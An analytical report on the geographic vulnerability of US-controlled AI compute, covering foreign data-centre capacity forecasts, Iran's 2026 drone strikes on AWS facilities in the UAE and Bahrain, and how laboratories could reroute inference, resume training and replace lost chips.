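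Local opposition to data centres is spreading. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reports that Texas has paused new permits, and DCD reported in September that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, had voted to pause new applications. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Lordstown, Ohio, where a Stargate site is under construction, has banned future data centres, and that residents have opposed another Stargate site in Michigan.

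A developer that cannot build in one county usually has alternatives closer than Abu Dhabi, such as moving to another state or installing gas turbines on the site. None of the five largest campuses planned in the United States is in Texas, so the pause does not affect them directly. Domestic limits therefore seem more likely to move projects within the country than to send many abroad, unless those limits become much more common.

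Foreign governments are also trying to attract these projects. In the UAE, state-backed bodies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. One project due in 2027 combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock, and a new 1 GW gas plant will serve data centres. The UAE will need both, since according to The National, the first gigawatt of Stargate would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do now, and the full campus would raise national consumption by a quarter.

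Splitting the campus across several sites would cost more, because each site would need its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. It would also make the campus less suitable for large training runs, which matter most to the AI race. The war may therefore have made Abu Dhabi less attractive for training, while leaving the case for local inference largely intact.

### The foreign share in 2030

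Planned American capacity is far larger than the foreign capacity in the table. Epoch AI expects the five largest American campuses to reach these sizes:

| Campus | Planned IT power (MW) | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 | 2028 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,531 | 2027 |

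Together they would have 9.1 GW, compared with 1 GW at Stargate UAE. Epoch AI lists a project only if construction has started and completion is reasonably likely, so this comparison leaves out most speculative American plans.

As a starting point for a rough 2030 forecast, Globaia's (2026) copy of Epoch AI's data shows total capacity at the sites Epoch AI tracks growing from 13.3 GW in September 2026 to 35.7 GW in January 2030. Compute at these sites would grow from 13.9 million to 64 million H100-equivalents over the same period. Existing compute would make up only about 22% of the 2030 total, so the foreign share in 2030 depends mainly on where companies build from now on.

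Suppose that 11% of existing US-controlled compute is abroad, and that a fraction *a* of the new capacity is abroad. If new sites have the same compute per megawatt everywhere, the foreign share in 2030 is

0.22 × 11% + 0.78 × *a*.

Stargate UAE and the 92 MW at Narvik make up about 1.1 GW of the planned increase. If American companies add nothing else abroad, *a* is about 5%. The table shows how the result changes if Abu Dhabi also builds some of the other 4 GW for American users by 2030:

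| Capacity built in Abu Dhabi by 2030 | Foreign share of new capacity | Foreign share of all US-controlled compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 5% | 6% |
| 3 GW | 13% | 12% |
| 5 GW | 19% | 17% |

Each further gigawatt for American companies in Saudi Arabia, India, Japan or another foreign country would add two or three percentage points to the last column. The tracked sites include some owned by Chinese and other foreign companies, so they overstate the American increase. But Epoch AI does not yet count projects that start in 2027, which could also be running by 2030. Most of the tracked growth is in the United States, so including later projects would probably lower the foreign share.

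Delays at foreign sites make the higher rows less likely. OpenAI and its partners announced 200 MW in the UAE and 230 MW in Norway for the end of 2026. If both sites keep to their current schedules, they will have 292 MW by then, about two-thirds of the 430 MW announced. The British project has no date. Khazna's Ajman data centre, also in the UAE, is more than a year late.

American projects slip too. According to GlobeSt, Prometheus was on course to exceed 1,360 MW by late 2026, but its IT power was only 676 MW in November. Overheads may explain some of this gap, but even a generous allowance for them would bring the total to only about 1,010 MW. The September data also projected 16.7 GW at all tracked sites by the start of November. Epoch AI later counted 15.7 GW, even though it had added sites since September.

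Capacity from a cancelled contract can go to another customer. OpenAI withdrew from an expansion at Abilene, and the cloud company TensorWave lost a planned lease of up to 650 MW in Texas. But TensorWave then agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 MW at several data centres, and the Texas developer found another large customer for 600 MW, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*. The Narvik site also got a new tenant when OpenAI withdrew. Delays are therefore a stronger reason to discount the forecasts than individual cancellations.

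On this evidence, the foreign share in 2030 will most likely be near today's 11%, with a plausible range of 5% to 20%. That assumes little progress in Abu Dhabi beyond the first phase and one to three gigawatts of projects elsewhere abroad. Compute abroad would still grow several times over, because total compute is growing so quickly.

### OpenAI's dependence on Abu Dhabi

A single laboratory could depend on a foreign site much more than the national share suggests, and OpenAI is the clearest case. When finished, Stargate UAE would have about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI used for all its work at the end of 2025.

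If OpenAI's compute grows 2.5 times a year, the company will use about 11 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, and Abu Dhabi could supply 19% of them. If its compute only doubles each year, Abu Dhabi's share could be 29%. Both estimates assume that Stargate UAE opens on time and that OpenAI gets all of it, so they are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. The dependence looks smaller when measured in power, because Stargate as a whole has about 7 GW of planned capacity and a target of 10 GW, according to Quartz (2026).

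Losing Abu Dhabi could hurt OpenAI's ability to serve users more than its research. If OpenAI still uses half of its compute to serve users, and Abu Dhabi does only that work, the site would provide well over a third of OpenAI's serving capacity even with the faster growth. The loss would barely affect Anthropic, because the large sites it is known to use are all in the United States. Anthropic might also gain some of OpenAI's customers.

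## What happened when Iran struck Amazon's data centres in 2026?

Iran's 2026 attack on Amazon's data centres is the only real case so far of a state destroying American computing capacity abroad. According to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), it is believed to be the first time anyone deliberately targeted data centres with air strikes in a conflict. The strikes hit ordinary cloud regions, so they provide better evidence about outages and repairs than about the effect on frontier AI.

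### The strikes

The war began on 28 February 2026, according to The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026). American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases.

Iran struck Amazon's data centres the next day. In its public status log, AWS (2026) first reported a power problem in one of its three availability zones in the UAE, then said that "objects" had struck the data centre and started a fire. AWS identified the objects as drones nearly 36 hours after it first reported disruption, as The Stack noted. By then, drones had directly hit two AWS facilities in the UAE, and a nearby strike had damaged a third facility, in Bahrain.

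The strikes on AWS's data centres appear to have spanned 1 and 2 March, local time. According to AWS's log, the first UAE zone failed on the afternoon of 1 March. The second failed about 17 hours later, on the morning of 2 March, at almost the same moment as the zone in Bahrain. The log records when services failed, so the strike times are inferred. Some news reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, put all the damage on 1 March, possibly because the log uses US west coast time, in which the later failures also fell on 1 March.

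AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* describes another strike in Bahrain a few weeks after the first, and a last reported strike there in early April. One of these attacks came days after Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) threatened American companies. The IRGC claimed responsibility and a Bahraini ministry reported a fire, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). AWS lost a second Bahraini zone in April, and its whole Bahrain region went offline.

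On 21 July the IRGC claimed that its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Nobody had independently verified the claim when Altawell (2026) reported it in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*. AWS mentioned only the damage of March and April when it explained the loss of the region in September. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) notes that the region was already offline in July, so a strike then would have interrupted very little, although it could have destroyed equipment that AWS still hoped to repair.

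### What stopped working

Losing the first UAE zone caused fairly limited disruption. AWS routed traffic away from it, and customers already running their applications in several zones could keep operating. Some networking functions failed across the region, and new machines took longer to get in the remaining zones because so many customers wanted them at once.

The loss of the second zone was much worse. Customers could no longer start new virtual machines anywhere in the UAE region, and its main storage and database services often failed. The outage also spread to services that depend on those two, such as monitoring tools and the console customers use to manage their systems.

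Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) counted 37 disrupted services in the UAE at the end of April. AWS's log listed more than 100 in mid-November, though the two counts may use different categories. Two of the services on AWS's list, Bedrock and SageMaker, are for AI. Customers use Bedrock to run finished models and SageMaker to build and run their own. AWS listed both as disrupted in both countries, so the strikes did interrupt some AI work.

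Most of the customers that Tom's Hardware names are consumer businesses and banks. They include three large Emirati banks, the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company. Snowflake, an American data company, also reported disruption. Careem recovered by moving its operations to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*.

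AWS at first advised customers to use the other zones in the same region. After the second UAE zone failed, it told them to restore their systems in another region, "ideally in Europe", and later suggested the United States and Asia Pacific as well. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that customers bound by data residency rules could not legally do this and had to wait out the disruption.

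### Why the other zones were not enough

Availability zones protect customers well against accidents, because an accident at one site seldom causes one at another. Suppose that each of three zones has a 1% chance of a long outage in any year, and that the outages are independent. The chance that at least two zones have one in the same year is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. The chance that the outages overlap is lower still.

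If there is also a 1% chance each year of a war in which an enemy hits two of the zones, the chance of losing two zones rises to just over 1%, more than 30 times as high. Nearly all of that risk comes from the war. These percentages are invented, but with any realistic numbers, independent power and cooling hardly matter once a single cause can disable several zones. A fourth zone nearby would add little protection if the enemy could hit that one too.

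Events in the UAE region fit this reasoning. AWS had designed S3, its main storage service, to survive the loss of an entire zone. It kept working normally after the first strike and began to fail when the second zone went down.

The attacks did not have to be simultaneous to cause the breakdown, although Christian blames it on simultaneous strikes. The two UAE zones failed about 17 hours apart, and the failures in Bahrain were several weeks apart. In both countries, AWS lost the second zone before it could repair the first. This kind of redundancy depends on quick repair, so an attacker who can strike again within months doesn't need to hit everything at once.

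The gap between attacks gave customers time to leave. After the first zone failed, AWS began advising customers in Bahrain to move elsewhere, and most had done so by the time the region went offline in April. An attack that disabled both zones on the first day would have affected many more customers before they could move.

The third UAE zone escaped damage at first, but some of its services had problems because they relied on the damaged zones. By September AWS also counted the third zone as affected, without explaining what had changed.

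### The recovery

AWS's estimates of the recovery time grew from hours to months as it learned more about the damage:

| Date in 2026 | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours | Region working normally |
| 2 March | At least a day | At least a day |
| 30 April | Several months; region unreliable | Several months; region unavailable |
| 15 September | No date; AWS is replacing equipment | No date; next update in early 2027 |

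AWS could restore some functions with software alone. Within two days of the second UAE failure, customers could store new files there and read them back. Older files were harder to reach, because many were on equipment that AWS had not yet repaired.

AWS announced in September that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, describes this as permanent data loss. Most UAE customers had restarted in other regions, from backups or by copying data they could still reach.

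In mid-November, more than eight months after the first strike, AWS's log still listed both regions as disrupted, and its latest entry was from September. AWS says it will stay in both countries.

The war probably accounts for much of the delay. The United States and Iran were observing a truce by late April, but Tom's Hardware noted that starting repairs was risky because the talks could fail. The two countries signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but were exchanging fire again by July. A chip shortage may also have made replacement parts harder to find. A company repairing a similar site in peacetime would still face the shortage, but not the risk of its new equipment being bombed.

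### Iran's reasons and threats

Iran presented the attack as a response to military use of the data centres, not as an attempt to slow American AI. The IRGC said it had targeted the Bahrain facility because AWS hosts work for the American military there, according to Tom's Hardware. Kahn reports that Iran's Fars News Agency similarly cited the role of such centres in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities".

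AWS declined to comment on the claim, which may be partly or wholly wrong. The American military does use AWS, and several news organisations reported that it used Anthropic's model Claude during the strikes on Iran, for work such as intelligence assessment and target identification. But this does not mean the work was done in Bahrain. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that the government keeps its more sensitive cloud workloads in facilities in the United States, though he said Iran's strikes may have affected some contractors' data. It is not publicly known whether they disrupted any military computing.

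This motive differs from the one in Hendrycks and colleagues' account, where the attacker fears what an AI project may become. Iran's stated concern was what American forces were doing at the time, which makes a cloud region that runs finished models a more sensible target than a training campus. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London whom Kahn interviewed, expects more such attacks if data centres become hubs for military information. In that case, even sites that matter little to the AI race could be in danger.

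Iran has also justified treating the host states' own projects as targets. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* argues that the UAE made its AI projects vulnerable by hosting and assisting the forces that attacked Iran. The Iranian newspaper's account of events is partisan, but it is evidence of how Iran defends such threats.

Iran's threats soon extended beyond Amazon. In late March the IRGC published a list of 18 companies it might attack, including American technology giants and the Emirati company G42, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments and investors in the region not to give money,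 land or energy to AI companies that assist in attacks on Iran.

Iran carried out its threats against Amazon, at least in April, but it does not appear to have struck Stargate UAE. A Reuters report in September described the threat but mentioned no attack on the site, and OpenAI told Reuters that it was making "good progress" on the infrastructure. In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* quoted an executive at a state-owned AI company as saying that work there "never stopped". People involved in the project have an incentive to sound confident, but a damaging strike on one of the best-known building sites in the Gulf would be hard to hide.

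Iran's reasons for holding back are unclear. Stargate UAE had no confirmed computing capacity in operation, so a strike there would have delayed construction without interrupting any AI work. Iran may also have wanted to keep the threat in reserve, or it may have had more important targets in the war.

Other American companies continued to expand in the region. Oracle opened about two new data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia in the six months to October and planned more. But its regional applications chief told The National that the company was reluctant to say where they all were.

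### What the case shows about frontier AI

No AI laboratory is among the customers named by Tom's Hardware and Christian. This is unsurprising, because the strikes hit general cloud regions that serve banks and delivery apps, and where no frontier model is known to have been trained. The largest Amazon sites that Anthropic uses are in the United States.

The strikes probably had little effect on American compute. American companies controlled about 19 million H100-equivalents in March 2026, assuming that the world's stock was growing 2.5-fold a year and that they held about 80% of it. AWS does not give the number of AI chips at the damaged sites in its log. If the two regions together had 51,000 H100-equivalents, as many as CoreWeave's site at Øvrebø, and AWS lost them all, American companies would have lost, by a rough estimate, less than 0.3% of their compute, a setback of about one day.

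Nobody outside a laboratory could detect a one-day delay in a model's release. Iran did not destroy a large AI campus, so even if every training run and release went ahead on schedule in 2026, that would be weak evidence about whether destroying one would delay frontier AI by a week or a year.

The closest thing to a delay at a laboratory involves OpenAI's plans in Abu Dhabi. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that nobody had signed a lease for OpenAI's expected 20% of the campus by mid-September. But the plan dates from May 2025, and the parties still had no lease when the war began nine months later. The war may have prolonged their negotiations, but something else must have held them up at first.

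The case is more informative about *interrupted service*. The strikes disrupted two cloud regions for most of a year, but customers who could move were often working again within days or weeks. A laboratory that served users from a Gulf site might recover the same way if it had spare chips elsewhere. Careem's overnight move does not show that a laboratory could do the same, because AI work needs far more specialised hardware than a bank's website does.

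Permanent data loss is easier for a laboratory to avoid. A laboratory that kept its only copy of a model or training dataset at one foreign site could lose months of work along with the chips. A copy in another country would protect that work, and laboratories have a strong incentive to keep one because storage costs far less than their models are worth.

### The American response

The United States was already bombing Iran when Iran hit Amazon, so any later American attack might have been a response to the data centre strikes, but might equally have happened without them. The fighting that resumed in July does not settle the question, because Iran presented its claimed missile strike on Amazon that month as a response to an American attack on Darkhovin, the site of a planned Iranian nuclear power plant, according to TechSpot.

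Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres are a poor guide to what would happen if a rival attacked in peacetime. Iran had lost its leader and was under bombardment, so hitting a few Amazon buildings probably added little to the punishment it could expect. A state at peace with the United States would be starting the violence, and would have much more to lose.

In July, the month the fighting resumed, Washington published a rule that made it easier to send AI chips to the UAE. The rule placed the country in an export category with close American allies and let G42 and its cloud company Core42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, can also import chips for their Emirati sites without a licence.

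Epoch AI reported that the UAE was allowed 100,000 chips a year. If the rule works as EnterpriseAM describes, that allowance may no longer limit Stargate UAE, at least until April. The project's progress would then depend more on construction, power and chip supply.

Four months after drones hit two Amazon facilities in the UAE, the US government made it easier for Amazon and its competitors to put more chips there. The rule may not have been a response to Iran, since the UAE had lobbied for American chips for years and American companies stood to gain from selling and using them there. But it shows that the attacks had not persuaded Washington to keep American compute out of the Gulf.

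## Could the lost work move to other sites?

An AI laboratory could move its software to another site almost as quickly as the delivery company Careem did, but it would also need thousands of AI chips there, and those would probably already be in use.

### Rerouting requests to a model

Inference is easy to move because a finished model is a set of files that many sites can hold at once. Most of the data is the model's *weights*, or parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Kimi K2.6, a leading open model, has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes in the compressed form that Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in 40 seconds. Often the company would have nothing to copy and would only have to send customers' requests to a different site, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft already run OpenAI's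 or Anthropic's models in their own clouds, as Epoch AI notes.

Distance adds little delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip from Abu Dhabi to Frankfurt takes at least 50 milliseconds, and one to Virginia at least 110. Cables take indirect routes, so a more realistic range is about 100 to 200 milliseconds. Epoch AI models a typical answer as 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens per second. At that minimum speed, the answer takes about 29 seconds, so an extra 200 milliseconds lengthens it by less than 1%.

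The delay adds up when a model works as an agent, because it carries out a task in many steps and may wait for the customer's computers at each one. A hundred exchanges with a distant site could add 20 seconds, which hardly matters in a task that takes an hour. Delay matters more in live conversation, because people notice a pause of a few tenths of a second. Machines that need an immediate response cannot rely on a distant model.

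Data residency laws are harder to get around, because customers bound by them have to wait if the company has no second site in their country. Christian suggests that governments may eventually amend these laws to allow foreign backups, and a government whose own ministries had lost service would have a strong reason to do so. Until then, the host country would suffer most from this kind of outage, and frontier research in the United States could continue.

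### Restarting a training run

A laboratory saves copies of its model at intervals during training. Each copy, or *checkpoint*, contains the weights, the state of the training algorithm and the position in the training data, so the run can resume from that point on other chips.

Suppose a training run should take 60 days, and the laboratory saves a checkpoint every four hours and sends a copy to another country. If an attack destroys the cluster on day 30, the laboratory loses the computation since the last checkpoint that reached the other country. That loss averages slightly more than two hours, because copies take time to send, or about 0.1% of the run.

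The remaining 30 days of computation still need a cluster, and the delay depends almost entirely on which one the laboratory can get:

| Replacement cluster | Time to finish the run | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| Equally fast, ready after 3 days | 30 days | 3 days |
| Half as fast, ready after 3 days | 60 days | 33 days |
| Equally fast, ready after 60 days | 30 days | 60 days |

A cluster with as many chips as the lost one can still be slower if the connections between its chips are slower or if it mixes chip types. Colossus 1 in Memphis has over 220,000 chips, but Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that its mixture of chip types made it a poor fit for training frontier models. SpaceXAI leased it to Anthropic, which planned to use it mainly to serve customers.

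Large clusters are also priced differently on the rental market. In November 2026 Elon Musk said that rents were still rising for large, complete training clusters but falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips, according to *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Musk's company rents out such clusters, so he has an interest in saying that their price is rising. But if he is right, the chips that are easiest to rent are the least useful for restarting a large run.

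### Training across several sites

A lab that cannot find one large cluster might combine several smaller ones. This is difficult with ordinary training because all the chips exchange results after every step, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished.

A method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, makes the exchanges much rarer. Each of *M* sites starts with the same weights θ, trains its own copy for *H* steps on its own share of the data, and ends with slightly different weights θₘ. The sites then calculate the average difference,

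Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (θ − θₘ),

and use it to update the shared model before the next round. If *H* is 24, they send about one twenty-fourth as much data. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that variants of the method have worked for models of up to 10 billion parameters, with up to 500 times less communication. They also tolerate delays of several seconds per exchange, far longer than a signal takes to cross an ocean.

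The original method still has to wait for every site. Google researchers removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) by dividing the chips into groups that train at their own pace. A central program merges whichever updates arrive in time, and if one group fails, the others continue.

The researchers tested this by simulating 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the cluster. With eight groups, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can also drop failed chips. The resulting models were about equally good. A 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text tests with the new method and 69.7 with the conventional one.

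The simulated failures were temporary, and an attack could remove a whole site permanently, but the same design should limit that damage too. If a laboratory spread the 60-day run equally over eight sites and lost one on day 30, the other seven would need about 34 more days to finish, so the run would end about four days late.

The method can also use chips that become available during a run. In another experiment, the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four groups of chips and added twelve more groups from other locations for half of the computation. This shortened training by 38%, where the most possible was 50%. The same additions made conventional training only 20% faster, and smaller additions made it slightly slower. A laboratory that had lost its main cluster could therefore make some use of leftover capacity at distant sites.

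These results come from fairly small models. The largest in the Google study had 9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Kimi K2.6 (although Kimi uses only some of its parameters for each token). The real experiments ran on thousands of chips, not hundreds of thousands. Laboratories may have run larger experiments without publishing them.

The method also has drawbacks. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) argues that less communication makes it harder to merge the sites' work well. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) keeps the chips busier by letting the sites' copies differ slightly after each exchange, but finds a trade-off with training stability. A laboratory would also need to have the software ready before an attack, because switching a frontier run to a new method halfway through would be risky.

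Training a model across several sites would make the run easier to recover if one site were destroyed, but it would also make foreign sites more useful for frontier work. A site in Norway or Abu Dhabi that is too small to train a leading model alone could supply an eighth of the compute for a larger run, which would give a rival more reason to attack it.

### Is there spare capacity?

Laboratories do not publish how busy their chips are. Prices and limits on customers are the best indirect evidence available, and in the spring of 2026 both pointed to a severe shortage.

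Renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $4.08 an hour in April, up from $2.75 two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. CoreWeave had raised its prices by more than 20% and begun asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic's service for software developers was available 98.95% of the time over 90 days, which amounts to about 23 hours of outages. Established cloud companies typically achieve 99.99%, which would have meant 13 minutes of outages over the same period.

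In April, Microsoft's GitHub stopped accepting new subscriptions for its coding assistant, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google capped Meta's use of its Gemini models because Google did not have enough capacity, and that Meta told its staff to use fewer tokens.

By late November the market for rented chips had loosened somewhat. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres, had cut its asking price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to sublet servers they had rented (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*).

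But chips were still much more expensive than in April. The older H200 rented for about $6.53 an hour in November, more than a Blackwell chip had cost during the spring shortage. The comparison is rough because the prices come from different kinds of deals, but it does not suggest that many chips were idle.

The largest block of chips that looked likely to become available was also small. Anthropic may not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX has begun offering to other customers for early 2027. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so these chips would replace less than 2% of the nearly 3 million H100-equivalents that American companies probably had abroad in mid-2026. After an attack in November, a new tenant would also have had to wait weeks for them.

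Existing contracts limit what a company could rent in an emergency. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts Google's cloud backlog, the value of services that customers have ordered but not yet received, in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A laboratory looking for replacement capacity would compete with those customers. Much of the backlog is for future years and for capacity that Google has yet to build, so it does not prove that all of today's chips are in use.

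American data centres probably have more spare capacity at night. The Decoder reports that in late March Anthropic tightened its limits at busy times and temporarily doubled customers' allowances at quiet times, which suggests that it had spare chips for part of the day. Noon in Abu Dhabi is three or four in the morning on the US east coast, so some requests from the Gulf would reach American data centres when they were least busy. But laboratories can also use quiet hours for research, in which case the extra requests would take chips from researchers.

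A company could probably lose a small site with little disruption. To replace a site with several hundred thousand H100-equivalents within weeks, it would have to take chips from other work.

### Who would give way?

Frontier developers use only about 40% of US-controlled compute, so much of the work running on it is unrelated to frontier AI. Destroying all the compute abroad would remove 11% of the total. If the other users absorbed that entire loss, they would lose about 18% of their compute.

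Google and Meta could free some of their own compute for the lost work, for example by using simpler systems to recommend videos and advertisements. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their compute, so they would have to outbid other customers or persuade a cloud company to favour them. The share of the world's compute that is used for other work, and that the labs could take over, may also shrink. In an illustration from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, reaching about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five.

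A laboratory that could not obtain outside capacity would have to choose between serving its customers and doing research. Suppose it has 100 units of compute and, like OpenAI in 2025, uses half to serve customers and half for research and training. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of a flagship model takes about 12% of research and training compute at the Chinese developer MiniMax, excluding its video models, and considers OpenAI's share similar. The flagship run would then take about 6 units, and experiments and other research about 44.

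If an attack destroys 15 units, the laboratory can divide the loss in several ways:

| Who gives way | Serving customers | Experiments | Flagship run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers only | 50 → 35 (−30%) | 44 | 6 |
| Experiments only | 50 | 44 → 29 (−34%) | 6 |
| Both, in proportion | 50 → 42 (−16%) | 44 → 37 (−16%) | 6 |

The flagship run continues at full speed in all three cases. But if the laboratory cuts experiments, later models may suffer, because researchers use experiments to work out what to do in the next run. To protect all its research, the laboratory would have to absorb the whole loss by cutting the compute that serves customers.

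Free users would probably lose access first, since they bring in little or no revenue. If they used 40% of the serving capacity (an invented figure), cutting them off would release 20 units, more than the attack destroyed. The company could also raise prices or delay new products that need a lot of compute.

Laboratories used several such measures during the 2026 shortage. OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, partly to free compute for coding and business products. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Anthropic made subscribers reach their limits sooner at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from using its flat-rate subscriptions. Anthropic had also lowered its coding tool's default thinking setting, which can save compute without turning customers away.

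Research may have suffered as well. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was making "very tough trades" about projects it could not pursue because it lacked compute, Hindustan Times reports. Outsiders are less likely to learn of a cancelled experiment than a new usage limit, so research was probably less protected than the public record suggests.

Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 in May also shows that AI companies don't always give customers the lowest priority for compute. Epoch AI estimates that the site has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic said it would use this capacity mainly to relax limits on paying customers. That may have been an easy decision because the site is unsuitable for training, but Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to keep those customers.

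A laboratory can't put research ahead of customers indefinitely, because customers help pay for the research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. It could probably cover a few weeks of lost sales from cash or new investment. After many months of poor service, it might have to rent fewer chips, and research would shrink even if it had priority. Customers can also leave quickly. The founder of the software company Retool said he preferred Anthropic's model but had switched to OpenAI because of outages. Such a switch hurts Anthropic but doesn't reduce total American AI capacity, although OpenAI then needs chips to serve the new customer.

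Some chips that serve customers cannot be switched to research. Epoch AI points out that when a cloud company runs a laboratory's model for its own customers, the laboratory may have no control over those chips. Other chips may be too slow or too poorly connected for a large training run. If an attack destroyed the only suitable cluster, cutting off every free user would not free the chips needed to resume the run.

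The size of the loss matters most. A 15% loss is larger than the 11% of compute that American companies would lose on average, by the central estimate, if an attacker destroyed everything they have abroad. OpenAI could be much more exposed in 2028, when Abu Dhabi might supply up to 29% of its compute. If it lost that compute, protecting all its research could mean cutting service to customers by as much as 58%, so it would probably have to slow its research as well.

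## How long would it take to replace the chips and buildings?

A laboratory that lost a large site could ration its remaining compute for a while. To recover fully, it would need new chips, a building with enough electricity to run them, and money for both. Whichever of these took longest to obtain would determine how long the recovery took.

### The loss in weeks of output

Even a large loss would equal only a few weeks of the world's chip production. Output has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 led a surge in sales, according to Epoch AI. Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not appeared in its reported sales by July 2026.

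Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. That was 65.5% of the total in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, so all the suppliers it covers shipped about 4.5 million. With growth of 2.5-fold a year, output in the third quarter of 2026 was

4.5 million × 2.5^(3/4) ≈ 9 million,

or about 700,000 a week.

Sales of Google's chips are consistent with this estimate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that they rose from 976,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 to about 2 million in the third quarter of 2026. But nearly all of the increase came in that final quarter, partly because Google switched to more powerful chips, so output in any one quarter can be well above or below the trend.

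| Compute destroyed (H100-equivalents) | For comparison | Time to produce as much |
|---|---|---|
| 51,000 | CoreWeave's site at Øvrebø | Half a day |
| 253,000 | First phase of Stargate UAE | 2 to 3 days |
| 1 million | – | 10 days |
| Nearly 3 million | All US-controlled compute abroad in mid-2026, central estimate | 4 weeks |
| 5 million | The same, high estimate | 7 weeks |

American companies have probably added capacity abroad since mid-2026, but chip output has grown too, so the last two rows should still be roughly right. If output keeps growing at this rate, it will reach about 2.7 million H100-equivalents a week in early 2028. The 2 million in the finished Stargate UAE would then equal about five days of production.

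Getting replacement chips would take much longer, because other buyers have already ordered the ones that factories will make in the coming weeks. Even after delivery, a chip may sit unused for a month or more.

### Why factories cannot simply make more

An AI chip has two main components. *Logic dies*, which manufacturers cut from silicon discs called wafers, do the calculations. *High-bandwidth memory* supplies the dies with data fast enough to keep them working. Packaging then joins the two. A shortage of logic dies, memory or packaging capacity limits the number of finished chips.

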